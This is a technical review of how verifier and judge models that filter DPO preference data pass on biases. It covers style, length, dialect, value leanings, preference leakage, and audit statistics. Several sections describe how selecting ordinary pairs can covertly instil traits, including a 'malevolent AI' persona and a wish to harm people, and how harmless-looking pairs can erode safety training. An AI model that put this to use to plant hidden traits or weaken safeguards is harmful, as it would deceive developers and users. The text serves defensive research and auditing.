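| No filter | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| One verifier | 60% | 90% | 14% |
| One of three | 94% | 99.9% | 19% |
| Two of three | 65% | 97% | 14% |
| Three of three | 22% | 73% | 7% |
| Ten of ten | 0.6% | 35% | 0.4% |

Under a unanimity rule, each extra verifier multiplies the odds that a surviving pair is informal by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The same rule also reduces random errors, cutting the fault rate from 6.9% with one verifier to 0.4% with three at the error rates assumed earlier. A developer who tracks only the fault rate would see a clear improvement and miss that the remaining share of informal pairs had halved.

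This effect is weaker when the verifiers' rejections overlap. If all three reject exactly the same pairs, unanimity leaves the informal share at 14%, as one verifier would. Real verifiers often make the same mistakes, as Kohli found with nine judges, so the share would probably fall between 7% and 14%. Strict consensus also enlarges only the biases that the verifiers share, since opposite biases can cancel out. If one verifier accepts 60% of informal answers and 90% of the others, and another does the reverse, requiring both approvals keeps 54% of each kind.

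The same arithmetic applies to topics. For example, UltraMix's first filter removed many information-seeking prompts. Styles are harder to count than topics, though, and a developer can protect a style from the filter only after thinking to measure it.

### Changing the contrast

DPO gets no training signal from a feature that both responses in a pair share. Removing a pair in which both responses are informal therefore shrinks the training set but does not push the model away from informality. That push comes from pairs in which only one response is informal.

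Suppose the informal response won in 500 of 1,000 such pairs. A verifier with the same bias that checks only the chosen response would keep 300 of the informal winners and 450 of the formal ones. The formal response would then win 60% of the remaining pairs, even if every remaining label is correct. If the model could learn only from the difference in style, the DPO loss would be lowest when the margin in favour of formality was $\log(450/300)$, or about 0.41.

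That margin is a difference in implicit rewards, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies the odds of a formal answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that initially wrote half its answers informally would end up doing so less than 2% of the time, compared with 40% if it imitated the chosen responses. With three unanimous verifiers, the margin triples. Real training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so these figures are closer to a limit than a forecast. But overshooting does happen, as it did with the model that learned to put headings everywhere after training on pairs with three headings against two.

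The tilt arises because the verifier checks only the chosen response. If it had to approve both responses, pairs won by the informal response would survive filtering as often as pairs won by the formal one. Requiring both to pass works for a safety rule that both must obey, but not for a quality standard, because a useful pair needs one response to be worse than the other.

### Length, position and flattery

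Judge models can favour a response for its length, its place in the prompt, or its similarity to their own style. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the known weaknesses of these models.

A position bias does little lasting harm if the pipeline shuffles the order of the responses, as Liu and colleagues' pipeline did. The judge still makes mistakes on close pairs, but these mistakes favour the better and the worse response about equally, so they add noise rather than a consistent bias. If the pipeline always shows the chosen response first, a judge that favours the first response will approve too many pairs of every kind.

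Shuffling the order of responses can't remove a length bias, because moving a response doesn't change its length. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Preference Leakage* that length has much less effect in AlpacaEval 2 than in the first version. Factuality filters tend to favour short or vague answers, and that bias reached a trained model in the experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues described earlier. If a pipeline combines a fact-checker with a judge that favours long answers, the two biases may offset each other, but only by luck.

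Judges can also reward agreement with the user. According to *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), earlier studies found that responses matching the user's views are more likely to win comparisons, and that training a model on such preferences can make it less truthful and more flattering. A verifier that checks facts could catch a flattering falsehood, but not flattery about matters of opinion.

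### Favouring text from related models

Judges also favour models trained on text the judges wrote. Li and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then trained a separate copy of a small model, the student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

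To measure the bias, let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$. Let $A_i$ be the average of the win rates that judges $i$ and $j$ give that student, and define $A_j$ in the same way for the student of model $j$. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

A score of 20% could mean that each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other judge does. If both judges had identical preferences, the score would be zero.

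With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B. All the large scores involve Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may rate similar responses highly. If so, they would also be a poor pair of independent verifiers.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that produced the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B:

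| What changed | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the answers that the student imitated | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text wrote them, for the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's text wrote them, for different prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| Judge only chose between responses, and the student trained with DPO | 5.2% |

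The last row is the closest to filtering. The judge's preferences reached the student through verdicts alone, but much more weakly than through text. A score of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of roughly 53% and 47%, and chance may account for some of that gap. A verifier that also repairs responses would pass on its style through the text, which seems to be the stronger channel based on the other rows.

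The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. A small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the students had picked up distinctive habits. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. That test used a newer Gemini judge, so its starting score differs. The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

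*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models similarly favour the style of the language model they were built from. It warns that a target model from the same family may receive inflated rewards whatever the quality of its answers, and that this is hard to correct because style is entangled with content. The paper's evidence comes from the reward models' scores, so the effect on a trained model is an inference.

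Preference leakage also makes evaluation harder. A judge that played no part in the filtering can still share the verifier's bias if both come from the same model family. It would then rate the trained model too highly because the model's outputs share the traits that led the verifier to keep the data.

### Dialect

A verifier can be less accurate for some groups of users. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used fixed grammar and spelling rules to convert 1,843 RewardBench prompts, along with a better and a worse response to each, into the dialect. Average accuracy in picking the better response fell from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

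The fall in accuracy alone would hardly change the mix of data. If a filter removed every pair whose label didn't match the average reward model's ranking, a dialect that made up 20% of the pairs before filtering would still make up about 19% afterward. But individual mistakes can be serious. One reward model scored a refusal higher when a prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the same request was in the dialect.

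When a prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored responses in mainstream English higher than the same responses in the dialect. DPO training on pairs selected by these scores could teach the target model to avoid the dialect, even with people who use it.

The size of this preference is uncertain because the conversion rules produce some odd text, such as "uploat" for "upload". In an earlier evaluation, speakers of the dialect rated texts with such respellings only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 human-written texts in both varieties, mostly from social media, six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts, unlike normal preference data, but the results suggest that unnatural spelling partly explains the original preference.

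It is also unclear whether a model should reply in African American Language. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. Mire and colleagues did not train any models on the reward models' choices, so their evidence is only about the reward models themselves.

### Moral and political leanings

A reward model's values depend partly on the language model it started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models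 did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement. The Llama models' top ten included an average of 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

Preference training did not remove the difference. One developer used the same preference data to train a reward model on each base, and the Gemma version gave its top scores to forms of "Love" while the Llama version gave them to forms of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models. In all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models they compared, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". The gap generally grew with model size, so larger verifiers may differ more in their values.

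Many reward models seem to share other leanings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven of them score the possible answers to 493 opinion-poll questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but ranking the groups by how well each model matched them gave a similar order. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 overall, and higher for groups defined by income (0.91) or political party (0.83). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Steering the models towards particular groups through the prompt did not overcome their biases.

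Part of this agreement may come from the method. A reward model that hardly distinguishes between the answers gives them nearly equal probabilities, which will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. That would help explain why groups with strong political views ranked low.

The two studies give a reason to build a panel from different base models. A Llama verifier and a Gemma verifier might offset each other's bias toward freedom or love, but a unanimity rule would compound any bias they share. Neither study trained a target model on the reward models' choices, and one-word answers and poll options differ greatly from the long responses that verifiers usually judge, so the effect on a trained model could be much smaller.

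### Can labels alone carry a bias?

The biases discussed so far concern visible features of the text, such as length or dialect. Magistrali and colleagues tested whether a judge could pass a preference to a student model when the responses contained nothing related to it. They asked a neutral student to continue lists of numbers and collected five continuations per prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, instructed to love a certain animal. For each prompt, they labeled the continuation whose probability rose most under that instruction as chosen and the one whose probability rose least as rejected.

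The student trained on these pairs with DPO, then answered multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. When the judge had a strong preference for cats, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control. When Magistrali and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the student's preference fell by 7.9 points. The judge supplied only one bit of information per pair, and the student wrote all the text itself.

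The total difference between normal and swapped labels was 13.3 points with DPO, but only 1.2 when the student imitated the preferred continuations. Li and colleagues found that imitation passes on more of a judge's preferences than DPO does, but their student imitated text written by the judge or a related model. When the text comes from a neutral source, the judge's bias lies mainly in the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, and imitation trains only on the preferred responses.

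The effect varied by animal and was weakest for pandas. A second round of judging and training sometimes strengthened it, which is a concern for pipelines that repeatedly filter a model's own outputs. The judge had an explicit instruction to favour an animal, and the method used the judge's exact probabilities. Magistrali and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of judges that give written verdicts, as most verifiers do.

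### Logit-linear selection

Selection can have a similar effect on ordinary preference data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced logit-linear selection, which picks pairs from an existing dataset to instil a chosen trait. It begins with a prompt $s$ that describes the trait, such as an instruction to love owls. A selector model $M$ then scores each pair by how much that prompt shifts its preference between the two responses:

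$$\Delta_s = \log\frac{P_M(y_c \mid x, s)}{P_M(y_r \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{P_M(y_c \mid x)}{P_M(y_r \mid x)}$$

Suppose that without the trait prompt, the chosen response has a log probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, a gap of 2. With the trait prompt, the log probabilities are −41 and −43.5, a gap of 2.5. The pair's score is the increase in the gap, 0.5, even though the prompt made both responses less likely. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains another model on them with DPO, without the trait prompt.

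*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes the experiments, which used a general-purpose preference dataset called Tulu 2.5. The team kept the top tenth of the pairs and removed any directly related to the trait. When the trait was love of a particular animal, they removed every pair that mentioned the animal, and when it was answering in another language, they used only English pairs. A third trait was the persona of an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. In each case the trained model took on the trait. For example, a model trained on pairs that never mentioned elephants warned, in an answer about personal budgeting, of "the elephant in the bushes".

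The explanation is that many tiny tendencies add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues start from evidence that the log probability of a response is approximately a product of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and response:

$$\log P_M(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(x, y) \rangle$$

Adding a trait prompt changes $\phi$ and so moves the model in one direction. Nearly every preference pair, whatever its subject, leans slightly towards or away from that direction. Training on thousands of pairs that lean towards it moves the model in almost the same way as the trait prompt would, while the pairs' other effects mostly cancel out.

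An example with invented numbers shows why no reader would notice the bias. Suppose each pair pushes the model towards or away from a trait by a random amount, with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. About 51% of the pairs then push towards the trait. Over 25,000 pairs, the total push is about 500 on average, with a standard deviation of only 158. Logit-linear selection makes the average push per pair far larger.

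### Does the effect transfer between models?

The selector can be a different model from the one being trained. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the effects transfer across model families, which they attribute to similarities in how different models represent text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, a selector with only one billion parameters. They selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to instil either flattery or a wish to harm people. They then trained the selector and four other models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on each selection. Training on the selected pairs increased the intended trait relative to the original models, and did so more than training on random pairs.

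Training settings also affect how strongly hidden traits transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found more transfer when training kept the model closer to its starting point. Updating only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, passed on more of the trait than updating the whole model. Raising $\beta$ in DPO also increased transfer, and with a small $\beta$ they saw none.

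That is the opposite of the earlier calculation's result, in which a small $\beta$ magnified a visible tilt towards formality. The calculation assumed that the model could learn only style. With real pairs, a model can reduce the loss in many other ways, and a loosely constrained model can fit the details of individual pairs. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained model has to fit the data in a simpler way, such as by adopting the trait. Developers therefore can't count on cautious training to keep hidden biases out.

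### What this means for an ordinary verifier

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately selected for a trait by scoring every pair for it and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth or less. When a verifier scores pairs for factuality or safety instead, any connection between its scores and an unrelated trait is accidental.

A rough calculation shows how much weaker an accidental effect should be. It assumes that a verifier's scores and the trait scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.1.

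| What the filter keeps | Rise in the average trait score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Top 72% by the verifier's score | 0.05 |
| Top 3.4% by the verifier's score | 0.22 |
| Top 3.4% by the trait score itself | 2.2 |

Deliberate selection raises the trait's average nearly fifty times as much as the lenient filter does. But a strict filter shifts the average more than four times as far as a lenient one, and some pipelines are that strict. Yao and colleagues' pipeline kept only 3.45% of responses. A panel of verifiers doesn't solve this if its members share the bias, because averaging their scores removes random error but not the bias, so the averaged score correlates more strongly with the trait.

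It is still unclear whether such weak leanings noticeably change a model. Hu and colleagues cite two 2026 studies as early evidence of similar effects outside datasets built to produce them. A filter can reshape a model's personality even when none of the pairs it admits looks wrong, but this does not mean every filter does.

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung et al., ICML 2026) showed that individually harmless preference pairs can together weaken a model's safety training, so a dataset can be unsafe even if every pair passes an individual check.

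### Detecting what a whole dataset teaches

Reading more pairs won't reveal an effect that exists only in the total. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes on the method, conclude that an audit has to consider the dataset as a whole. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues published a way to do this, called SALVE. It searches for an instruction that would make an untrained model behave as though it had trained on the data:

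1. Freeze the model and put a block of adjustable numbers where its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) would normally go.
2. Adjust these numbers to make the DPO loss on the dataset as low as possible.
3. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the numbers into words.
4. Build the description one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that give the lowest loss on a sample of the data.

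SALVE was applied to the pairs selected for flattery and for harm, and one prompt it recovered for the harmful trait began, "Imagine you're a malevolent AI." Another model then read each recovered prompt and predicted how the training would change behaviour, and a judge checked whether any prediction matched the trait. For almost every model, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt that scored highly on this test. Prompts recovered from random pairs in the same dataset were nearly always generic and scored close to zero.

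The recovered text can include invented details. One prompt about flattery contained a remark about carbohydrates, and prompts from a Chinese-developed model sometimes switched into Chinese. Recovering a trait from the data also doesn't prove that training on that data would instil it. In separate tests with number sequences, SALVE often recovered the hidden preference from data that had barely changed the student model.

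A developer could run SALVE on the filtered data and on a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered data, then compare the results to see what the filter added. So far, Hu and colleagues have tested SALVE only on datasets built to carry a hidden effect. They warn that a single recovered prompt may reflect only a dataset's most prominent effects, so SALVE could miss the slight bias that an ordinary verifier is most likely to leave.

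## How can a verifier be tested before its decisions are used?

An improvement in the trained model doesn't show how many faulty pairs the filter missed or how many sound ones it discarded. Yeh and Li acknowledge this limit of PrefCleanBench and propose a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels. A developer can similarly audit a sample of the verifier's decisions before training.

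### Sampling what the filter kept and what it discarded

The audit needs one random sample from the admitted pairs and another from the discarded ones. People who know the subject, such as clinicians for medical claims, label each pair on each criterion. They should see the two responses in random order, without the original label or the verifier's verdict, since either could sway them.

Take 100,000 pairs, a quarter of them faulty, and the single verifier assumed earlier, which passes 20% of faulty pairs and 90% of sound ones. If people label 300 pairs from each pile, a typical result would be:

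| | Admitted | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the pile | 72,500 | 27,500 |
| Faulty pairs in the sample of 300 | 21 | 218 |
| Sound pairs in the sample of 300 | 279 | 82 |
| Estimated faulty pairs in the pile | 5,100 | 20,000 |
| Estimated sound pairs in the pile | 67,400 | 7,500 |

The filter admitted 5,100 of about 25,100 faulty pairs, a false-pass rate of 20%. It discarded 7,500 of about 74,900 sound pairs, a false-rejection rate of 10%. The admitted sample alone would show that about 7% of the training data is faulty (between 5% and 10%, allowing for sampling error). It would not show how many faulty pairs the filter had caught or how many sound pairs it had discarded.

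A random sample of admitted pairs can contain no faults even when some admitted pairs are faulty. If 1% of the admitted pairs were faulty, 300 random pairs would all be sound with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the fault rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 2,000 faulty pairs in a training set of 200,000. In general, a clean sample of $n$ pairs gives an upper limit of about $3/n$. One fault in 300 pairs raises the limit to 1.6%, and three faults raise it to 2.6%.

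The same limits apply to each group of prompts separately. If the 300 pairs cover ten topics equally, finding no faults in one topic's 30 pairs shows only that its fault rate is below about 10%. Overall rates can also hide large differences between groups. A verifier that wrongly rejects 55% of sound pairs on a tenth of the prompts and 5% on the rest has an overall false-rejection rate of 10%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for separate error rates in different parts of the data. An audit can also account for these differences by drawing a sample from each important group and weighting the results by group size.

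Human mistakes matter most when faults are rare. If 1% of pairs are faulty and a reader mislabels 5% of all pairs, the reader will report a fault rate of about 6%. A second reader should therefore check at least every reported fault. If the developer changes a threshold because of the audit, the new filter should be tested on a fresh sample, because the developer used the old one to choose the threshold.

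### When most flags are false alarms

A verifier can be highly accurate overall and still be wrong most of the time when it flags a rare fault. Suppose it gives the right verdict on 95% of faulty pairs and 95% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 pairs, it would flag:

| Share of pairs with the fault | Faulty pairs flagged | Sound pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23,750 | 3,750 | 86% |
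| 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

VERI-DPO shows the same effect, as its strict flag was right 29% of the time for a fault found in 8% of claims. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a verifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate at a 1% fault rate.

Whether false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged pairs. In the 1% row, removing them discards 5% of the sound data, which may be acceptable if it also removes 95% of a dangerous fault. Swapping their labels instead would correct at most 950 pairs and mislabel 4,950 sound ones.

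Random sampling reveals little about rare faults. If one pair in 1,000 has a certain fault, a sample of 300 admitted pairs will probably contain none, even if the verifier misses every one. The developer can instead plant known faults, for example by inserting false claims into sound responses, and count how many the verifier passes. If it catches all of 100 planted faults, it passes fewer than about 3% of faults of that kind. Natural faults may be harder to spot, so it could pass a larger share of those.

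### Where to spend human labels

Concentrating on the items where models disagree can reduce the number of human labels needed. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes doing this for a benchmark of 500 records of AI agents at work, half safe and half unsafe. Four models from different families (QwQ, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) labelled every record. They all agreed on 273 and disagreed on 227. Two experts independently reviewed each record on which the models disagreed, and a third decided when the experts disagreed. People also checked a random 20% of the unanimous records, about 55, and confirmed every label they checked.

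Even with that clean check, about a dozen of the 273 labels, or 4 to 5%, could be wrong. The check is still useful evidence, because Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the items they agreed on, and at that error rate a sample of 55 would have had no errors only about once in 200 tries. However, the paper mentions double-blind review only for the split records, and people who can see a label may be inclined to confirm it. The records may also have been easier to judge than ordinary preference pairs, because the researchers generated each one from a plan that specified whether it should be safe.

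Reviewing disagreements makes sense for a benchmark, which keeps every record and needs the correct label for each. A filter that requires unanimity discards disputed pairs, so labeling them can only recover good data that would otherwise be lost. A developer using such a filter should instead check a random sample of far more than 55 unanimous approvals.

Shared mistakes may also follow a pattern that the developer can fix. In Kohli's study, "contradiction" was the correct answer for 16.5% of the items, but on the items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction". If an audit finds a similar pattern, the developer can rewrite the verifiers' instructions for that kind of case and retest the verifiers.

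### Using a few clean labels to correct many noisy ones

An audit can also correct the verifier's totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let $p$ be the share of items that the judge approves, $\nu$ its false-pass rate and $\mu$ its false-rejection rate. The true share of sound items is then

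$$\theta = \frac{p - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

The verifier in the audit example approved 72.5% of the pairs, so the formula gives $(0.725 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.1 - 0.2) = 0.75$, the correct share.

The answer is only as precise as the estimates of the two error rates. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels produce a 95% confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. That interval is narrower because the estimated share is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. For the verifier here, the same method needs about 400 labels, half on sound pairs and half on faulty ones.

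CleanRM applies the same idea to individual responses. It trains a reward model on responses that someone has marked good (1) or bad (0), with a small set of trusted marks as a guide. Pan and colleagues let the error rates differ from response to response, since some responses are harder to judge than others. The method has three steps:

1. A small network estimates $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each response. The formula above, with the recorded mark in place of $p$, turns these into a corrected mark.
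2. An optimal-transport calculation finds the cheapest way to match the corrected examples to the trusted ones. A match costs more when the marks differ or the responses are dissimilar. Training adjusts the network to lower the total cost.
3. The reward model trains with a loss that uses the estimated error rates to cancel out the effect of wrong marks on average.

With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.2$, for example, a recorded 1 becomes 1.14 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.29. A good response has a 90% chance of the first value and a 10% chance of the second, which averages to exactly 1. A bad response averages to 0. For a response marked good, the loss in the third step is

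$$\tilde{\ell}(1) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(1) - \mu\,\ell(0)}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

where $\ell(1)$ and $\ell(0)$ are the ordinary losses for a good and a bad mark. The loss for a response marked bad has the same form with the roles reversed. If the estimated rates are correct, the average loss equals the loss on the true marks.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets. They treated 5% of the training marks as trusted and added artificial errors to the rest. The table shows how well each reward model predicted the unaltered marks in the test data. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than always predicting the average.

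| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating error rates for individual responses made a large difference, especially on HelpSteer. CleanRM's lead over the best competitor was smaller, and several competitors had a lower average absolute error. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.67 without correction, 0.75 with the best competing method and 0.79 with CleanRM. These scores don't measure over-refusal, so some of the gain could have come from the model refusing more often.

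The trusted labels came from the datasets' original ratings, which contain errors, and artificial errors may be easier to model than real ones. The method also applies to single responses rather than pairs. For a dataset of 100,000, 5% is 5,000 trusted labels, far more than the 600 in the audit example, though tests on UltraFeedback suggest that using a fifth as many would reduce accuracy only slightly. A developer who tries this should keep the audit labels separate, because labels used to correct the data can't also provide an independent test of the correction.

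### How many human labels can a judge replace?

A judge model can reduce the number of human labels needed for an audit, but usually by less than half. The standard method has the judge score everything and people score a random sample. It then uses the average difference between the two on the sample to correct the judge's overall score. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method of this kind can make human labels go further than by a factor of

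$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge's accuracy is no higher than that of the model it evaluates. The factor is then at most two, however many items the judge scores. The proof uses only the true and predicted scores, so it also applies to a filter whose verifier's accuracy is no higher than the share of pairs that are sound. The next table applies the formula to three filters.

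| Sound pairs in the dataset | Verifier right on sound pairs | Verifier right on faulty pairs | Labels needed to match 1,000 without a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 80% | 540 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 610 |
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 860 |

The saving is smallest for rare faults because most of the verifier's flags are false alarms. In the first row, the verifier is right on 87.5% of pairs, more than the 75% that are sound. The factor-of-two limit therefore doesn't apply, but the saving is still below half. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, factors above two were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The human sample must also be random, because if people label only the disputed pairs, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

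A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still compare models unfairly, overrating one by ten percentage points and underrating another by ten. In the worst case, it can rank models backwards. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything that the judge gets right. They then differ only on questions where the judge is wrong, so every extra correct answer contradicts the judge and lowers the model's score. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, as the answer key for a general-knowledge test, the ranking of the top ten models changed substantially.

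### Controls for a training comparison

After the audit, the developer still has to test whether filtering improves the target model. If the filter removes 30,000 of 100,000 pairs, the model trained on the remaining 70,000 should be compared with one trained on a random 70,000, so that both have the same amount of data. Training another model on a random sample with the same mix of tasks as the filtered data would separate the effect of better pairs from the effect of a changed mix. The UltraMix experiments could not separate these effects.

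PrefCleanBench and VERI-DPO used some of the necessary controls:

| Control | PrefCleanBench | VERI-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of pairs removed at random | No | Partly: the same number of random pairs, with random labels |
| Held-out judge | Yes for average rewards, but GPT-4o also cleaned data for two methods | Yes: GPT-4o and two human readers |
| Response length | Not controlled | Controlled in the training pairs and measured in the results |
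| Repeated runs | None reported | Three for each version in the component tests, one for the main model |
| Over-refusal | Not tested | Not tested |
| Separate results for groups of people | No | No |

Lin and colleagues compared their filter with random subsets of the same size, and MPV's abstract reports over-refusal. VERI-DPO's control used random pairs with random labels, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing good pairs and how much from labelling them correctly. A control that used random pairs but marked the higher-scoring summary as chosen would separate the two effects.

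**Held-out judge.** Filtering can leave a model with mistakes that similar verifiers tend to miss. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, and the second was trained on filtered pairs. A judge approves 90% of correct answers from both models, but it approves 20% of the first model's wrong answers and 60% of the second's. It therefore approves 76% of the first model's answers and 84% of the second's, a false gain of eight points. Correcting both scores with the first model's error rates raises the false gain to 11 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for different models without justification. In its biology example, several correction methods favoured the wrong model with high confidence. People should therefore label a separate sample of each model's answers.

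Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 items and reported high agreement. That supports their use of GPT-4o, but all 50 items came from Anthropic-HH and involved only one cleaning method. Verdicts can also be biased despite high agreement, as Dorner and colleagues showed.

A developer can detect some effects of response length before training. When Liu, Ni and colleagues removed VERI-DPO's coverage and length controls, the chosen summaries had 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones, while with the controls the numbers were almost equal. Removing the controls also widened the average gap in contradicted claims between rejected and chosen summaries from 4.3 to 4.8, so a wider gap alone does not show that the pairs have improved. In the test on 1,000 later patients, the original and trained models both averaged ten claims per summary, so the trained model did not reduce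 contradictions by making fewer claims.

In VERI-DPO's component tests, GPT-4o's average rate of contradicted claims was 2.8 points lower for the full method than for random pairs. The standard deviations between runs were 0.45 and 1.1 points, so the difference is about four times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. Dropping conditions 3 and 4 changed the rate by 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs of the same method. A single run of each method would not have shown which difference to trust. For the later patients, the team also fixed the prompts, settings and analysis plan before looking at any results, so it couldn't choose the most favourable analysis afterwards.

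**Over-refusal and affected groups.** A safety test needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Small increases in over-refusal take many prompts to detect. If each model is given different prompts, it takes about 1,000 harmless prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces that number. Each group that the filter might affect, such as speakers of a particular dialect, needs its own test set. If a group makes up 5% of a test and its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point.
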